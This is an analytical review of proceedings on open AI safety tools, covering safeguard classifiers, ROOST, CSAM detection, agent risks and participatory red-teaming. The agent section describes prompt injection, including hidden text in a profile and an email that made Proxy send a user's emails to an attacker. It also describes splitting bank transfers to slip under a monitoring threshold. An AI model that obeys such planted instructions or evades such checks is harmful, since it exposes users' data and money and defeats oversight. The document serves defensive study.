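The tables also contain mistakes. The comparison distinguishes "safeguard LLMs", language models trained to recognise harmful content, from "programmable guardrails", packages for writing rules. The appendix swaps the two definitions, and lists Llama Guard as a programmable guardrail and NeMo Guardrails as a safeguard LLM. A developer who relied on the appendix could install a rule-writing package thinking it was a ready-made classifier. The comparison also lists Lynx, a 70-billion-parameter model for detecting invented facts, as a programmable guardrail. Prompt Guard appears twice in the list of filters against attacks.

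None of these mistakes changes the number of filters that work only in English or accept images. More seriously, the child-safety row omits Google's Content Safety API, which was already available and helps approved organisations find CSAM that nobody has identified before. François praised it in February 2025, two months before the proceedings were revised. Closed classifiers had therefore begun to fill the gap for new images, and the shortage was mainly of open ones.

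### ROOST and the newer tools

The largest attempt to fill these gaps is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), the non-profit that launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported that it had raised more than $27 million, while François's founder's letter in *Launching ROOST* gives $28 million. Its backers included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap did not join. ROOST supplies software, and each platform writes its own content rules.

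The convening's organisers describe its part in this modestly. Mozilla's *ROOST* reports that Mozilla gave a small seed grant for the research at Columbia that later became ROOST, and that the convening "helped shape some of the priorities". François, who led both the convening and the Columbia work, is now ROOST's president, so ROOST's accounts of its own success come from people with an interest in the proceedings' argument.

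ROOST has two main products, both originally developed by private companies. Discord donated Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens and helps staff investigate coordinated abuse. In early 2026, Osprey was processing more than 50 million events a day at platforms including Bluesky, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from the company Cove. Coop sends suspicious content to human reviewers, records their decisions and reports child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes the June 2026 version as the first free, open-source system of its kind. One unnamed user estimated that self-hosting Coop had cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%.

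These products address a problem that the grid barely covers. A filter only flags an image, and somebody then has to review it, decide what to do and file a report. A small company without a safety team may have no way to do this, even with a good filter.

The most important advance in detection came from a closed developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the November 2026 classifier, which can recognise CSAM that is not in any database, including AI-generated images. OpenAI estimated that, on user uploads, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Precision would therefore nearly double. Reducing flags by raising the old tool's threshold would have missed more abuse.

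Early users reported encouraging results, though these are harder to compare. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Another company, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first figure is the share of flags that were correct and the second is the share of abusive material found, so they don't show that the classifier works better on drawings.

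OpenAI offers approved organisations free access to the classifier through its API. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and Coop lets them do both. An open system that uses the classifier depends on a closed service for some of its detection, so its operators lack the control over the whole set of safety tools that François and colleagues count among the benefits of openness. There is a good argument for keeping this classifier closed, because offenders with a copy could alter an image until the classifier no longer flagged it.

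Newer open filters meet some of the five requests. In 2026, ROOST published PolicyLM, a small model from the company Musubi, and a guide to choosing open safety models. PolicyLM applies a policy the developer writes and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each category, so developers can set both the rules and the thresholds. Mistral's Shieldstral covers images as well as text and has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Roblox contributed a privacy tool that classifies personal information, but the benchmark is still missing. None of ROOST's announced tools is mainly for detecting bias.

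Some gaps became clearer as people used chatbots in new ways. In 2026, ROOST and the Quebec AI institute Mila agreed to develop safeguards for young people who turn to chatbots for friendship or emotional support. Mila (2026) argues that general-purpose filters aren't designed to detect the psychological signals in such conversations. François and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in some filters, which are trained on isolated pieces of text but used on dialogue. Mila has since released an open-source filter for suicide prevention.

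Progress on language support is harder to judge. François and colleagues cite an independent test in which Perspective API treated German as more toxic than other languages, even though German is one of the 18 languages it officially supports. A filter that supports more languages may therefore not work equally well in all of them. It is unclear how the filters of 2025 and 2026 would do in a similar test.

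Documentation has improved for CSAM detection. OpenAI published what ROOST calls the first model card for a CSAM classifier. The card lists weaker results on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video. A model card helps a company plan how many reviewers it needs, but it doesn't meet the request for an explanation of each decision.

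In the model card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks. On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced a study of the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. The study, led by the researcher Rebecca Portnoff, is also meant to produce a guide to evaluating these tools. ROOST is well placed to run it but not entirely disinterested, since OpenAI and Google helped fund ROOST and both have detection tools that work with Coop.

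## The research agenda for agents and public participation

Most of the tools in the survey check text or images, but in early 2025 developers were starting to release agents, which also act for their users. An agent might report that it has booked a hotel and a taxi, and a filter would pass this message even if the hotel were in a dangerous area and the taxi arrived there late at night. François and colleagues use this example to argue that a safety check for an agent has to cover its actions and their consequences as well as its words.

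They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it works in a complicated environment, acts on plain-language instructions with little supervision, or uses tools and makes its own plans. Simple programs have long made payments automatically when set conditions are met, but an agent built on a language model is harder to predict because it chooses many of the steps itself.

### From request to completed task

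François and colleagues divide an agent's work into five steps. The convening's case of choosing a babysitter shows what can go wrong at each:

1. The user makes a request. A parent who asks for "someone on Friday" may forget to mention that the child has a serious allergy.
2. The model works out what the user wants. It should ask about anything missing, but it may guess, for example by assuming that the parent wants the cheapest sitter.
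3. The agent plans the task. It may leave out a step, such as checking references, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.
4. The agent uses tools, such as a browser or a payment service. It may put the family's address in a public form or pay twice.
5. The agent completes the task. The booking can match the request exactly and still leave the child with an unsuitable person.

Using tools also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a babysitter's profile could contain hidden text telling the agent to send the sitter the family's contacts. Such an attack has worked on Proxy, a web agent from Convergence AI. In March 2025 Sayash Kapoor reported that one email could make Proxy summarise all the user's emails and send them to the attacker.

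Mozilla reports that participants distinguished safety from reliability. However, an agent can turn an ordinary reliability error into a harm. An agent that gets a date wrong may buy a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong day, whereas the same mistake by a chatbot is usually just annoying.

The proceedings also include a table of six example agents and frameworks, which is less useful than the five steps. Its entry for Genie seems to combine two products, because it describes a software engineering model but classifies it as a video-based agent and lists the risks of generated virtual environments. François and colleagues note that they weren't sure whether the legal product Harvey was an agent.

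### Harmless steps that do harm together

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that each look harmless, which François and colleagues call compositional risk. Their main example is a banking agent that can view balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payments. Each ability is useful and stays within the bank's limits, but together they let the agent move a large sum in small pieces.

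Suppose the bank's software alerts staff to any transfer of $10,000 or more. It would catch a single transfer of $30,000 but miss three transfers of $9,999. A check on the day's total would catch those too, because they add up to $29,997.

The bank can add up the transfers by recording only their amounts, times and source account. Judging whether they are suspicious also requires the recipients, the customer's original request, and any templates or payment rules the agent has created. The bank needs those rules because one created on Monday may not move money until Thursday. François and colleagues therefore want safety systems to track the user's intent, the agent's surroundings and the state of the task.

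More checking also means more false alarms. A customer who pays a builder and a removal firm on the same day could easily exceed $10,000. When each step is checked individually, a false alarm becomes more likely as the task gets longer. If a checker wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a task with 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one needless interruption.

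The developer has to check the sequence of actions so far before each one that matters. A single check at the end would interrupt less, but the money would already be gone. François and colleagues suggest that a second agent could do the checking. That agent might also be vulnerable to prompt injection, since it would have to read much of the same material.

The bank could also ask the customer to approve each new payment rule. That would interrupt the customer once, when the agent creates the rule, and wouldn't require the software to recognise a suspicious pattern.

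### Security and freedom to act

François and colleagues set out this trade-off for web agents as a scale with four steps, each adding a protection to the ones before. The products show the state of the market in early 2025:

| Protection | Example from early 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Proxy (Convergence AI) | The agent can take any action, but prompt injection can take it over |
| Prompt injection classifier | Computer use (Anthropic), Operator (OpenAI) | A separate model flags suspected injections |
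| Classifier for consequential actions | Operator | The user is alerted before the agent sends an email or makes a payment |
| Required human supervision | Operator | The user must keep the tab open and watch while the agent uses sites such as a bank's |

The order is plausible, but François and colleagues don't measure how much security each step adds or how much useful work it prevents. The last step also depends on the user paying attention. Users save little time if they have to watch an agent read email, and after approving fifty harmless actions they may not read the next request carefully.

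Their agenda for agents has five items, which are closer to topics than to questions:

- a taxonomy of agents' actions, with the risks of each and possible mitigations;
- a broader account of harm that includes the real-life consequences of apparently innocent actions;
- research on how people and agents interact, since many failures begin with a badly specified request;
- rules on who is accountable and liable when an agent does harm;
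- guardrails that keep the whole system to its goal and deal with compositional risk.

Defences against prompt injection have improved since then, but not enough to be reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack success rates reported by AI developers had been falling, but that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and an attacker with twenty tries would succeed about three times in four. The report's figures date from November 2025 and cover models released up to that July, so they may not describe the newest agents. One public competition it cited produced more than 60,000 successful attacks.

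Open tools for agents have made clearer progress, especially on the taxonomy and the guardrails. In January 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released a family of small open models, described in *AgentDoG* (2026), that assess an agent's whole sequence of actions. They use a record of each step that contains the agent's action and what it observed, such as a web page or a tool's output. The observations matter because an injected instruction appears in what the agent reads, and the agent's final message can look harmless.

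The Shanghai researchers also classify each failure by where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong, and what harm resulted. Earlier taxonomies often listed prompt injection, which is a cause, alongside unauthorised access, which is a result. Separating the categories lets a developer see whether to screen incoming web pages or reduce the agent's permissions. The models did better than existing guardrails in tests run by the laboratory, which also created one of the three benchmarks.

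Other developers are working on similar tools. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses some agents to attack a research assistant and others to defend it, much like the second agent François and colleagues suggested. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a move from guardrails that label text to systems that assess an agent's use of tools before harm occurs. Lawmakers and courts still have to decide who should pay when an agent empties the wrong account.

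### Why the public should take part

An engineer can count needless interruptions, but people have to decide which harms matter enough to justify them. François and colleagues argue that no model can be "aligned" for everyone, and give four reasons for seeking wider input:

- Affected people know about failures that developers miss.
- Outsiders can offset the conflicts of interest of companies that want to release a product.
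- People should have a say in systems that affect them.
- Wider participation supports public laboratories and independent researchers, so that knowledge doesn't collect in a few large companies.

The first two reasons are practical, and evidence could prove them wrong in a given case. The third would still apply even if participation didn't make a system any safer.

The proceedings list ten points where the public could contribute, from datasets to government policy. One is labelling training data. Developers often ask several people whether a comment is abusive and keep the majority answer, which can erase the view of the group the comment is about. Jury Learning, a method from Stanford University, instead trains a model to predict how each annotator would answer. The developer then chooses the mix of people on a simulated jury, and the jury's verdict becomes the label.

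Suppose 100 people label a comment about a minority, and ten of them belong to that minority. Eight of those ten call the comment abusive, as do 27 of the other 90. A majority vote therefore labels it harmless, since only 35 of the 100 called it abusive. On a jury of six members of the minority and six other people, the same rates would give an average of 6.6 votes out of 12 for "abusive", so the label would usually change even if everyone's opinion stayed the same.

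Affected groups can also do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that testers' values and professional priorities shape the results. A team of security engineers might look hard for ways to extract dangerous instructions but never check how a model describes people from a poor region.

Communities can also change the model itself. They can write example prompts and answers that reflect local customs, which a developer then uses to tune the model. Or they can rate pairs of answers, and the developer uses the ratings to build a reward model, a program that scores answers to guide further training. François and colleagues think example answers may shape behaviour more effectively than a list of written principles, though the examples are harder to produce. They worry that a reward model puts an intermediary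 between the community and the result.

Open weights make such tuning easier. But a community can also write a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions for how the model should behave, and this works with many closed models too. Wanting public participation is therefore only partly a reason to favor open weights.

### A trial of red teaming in South Korea

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, tried the second approach with students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as less able. Of 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers chose 20 who had experienced this prejudice. Each spent one session of 120 to 150 minutes trying to make language models produce harmful stereotypes, and received $38, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Before and after the task, they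 answered questionnaires on their mood, self-esteem and view of their group.

Participants drew on their experience of discrimination to devise strategies for exposing bias, and protecting other people gave them a sense of agency. But the work caused stress and led some to think worse of their own group.

This supports the idea that affected people bring useful knowledge, but it doesn't measure how useful that knowledge is. All 20 participants belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show whether they found more problems than outsiders would have. The researchers also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, a sensible precaution that may have removed some of the people the prejudice had hurt most.

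### Pay, consent and disagreement

François and colleagues acknowledge that participation can become unpaid labour for AI companies. They also cite research in which payment sometimes made people less willing to donate blood. This research is a weak reason not to pay red teamers, because spending two hours getting a model to insult your own group is much more like work than like donating blood.

The research agenda proposes clear ways to opt in and out as a first step towards informed consent. Opting out is simple before training starts, but afterwards a developer may have to retrain the model to remove one person's influence.

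Participatory methods do not determine who decides when communities disagree. In the jury example, the result depends on who is on the jury, which the developer chooses. Local models avoid some disputes by letting each community have its own rules. But a platform that serves several communities still needs a common rule for the comments they all see, and people within a community also disagree. If religious leaders and gay teenagers in the same town want different filters, the developer can't determine whose preference should prevail by collecting more opinions.

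### The agenda as a plan

The full agenda works better as a list of neglected problems than as a plan. François and colleagues call the work on agents urgent, but they don't rank the five tracks or the items within them. The agenda would not help a funder with money for one project choose between a multilingual filter and a study of liability. Some items also depend on others. For example, developers need a list of dangerous actions before they can test whether a guardrail covers them.

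The agenda rarely specifies who should do the work, though it does call on public institutions to contribute datasets. It sets no deadlines, budgets or measures of success. A measurable goal for guardrails might be an open checker that, in an independent test, stops 90% of a set of compositional attacks and needlessly interrupts fewer than 2% of ordinary tasks. For participation, a developer could report how many of a community's findings led to changes in the product.

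A one-day meeting could not commit other organisations' staff or money, but the agenda could still have proposed who should act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does this for outside audits of AI companies, listing eight next steps with a responsible group for each. For example, it recommends that policymakers create a body to oversee auditors and that leading AI companies pilot the most demanding audits. This was an easier task because it involved planning one institution rather than five fields of research.

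Research agendas on agents also need regular revision. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the previous year's agenda, partly because agents had become more capable and more widely used. François and colleagues said they intended to continue their work in further workshops.

The organisers have done the most to take up the agenda, through ROOST. Its 2026 roadmap, published as a draft for comment, is mainly about detecting and reviewing harmful content, so it follows the tracks on tools and filters more closely than those on agents and participation. According to ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons*, its partner Mila held a hackathon in March 2026 at which hundreds of people worked on protecting young chatbot users. They participated by building safeguards, which is a different role from deciding what those safeguards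 should block.

Outside researchers have cited the proceedings mostly on open models. Bengio and colleagues list them among several sources on the benefits of open weights and on making open models harder to misuse. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal concerns closed models, cite the proceedings in a footnote on the safety of open ones. Neither group cites the proceedings on agents or public participation.
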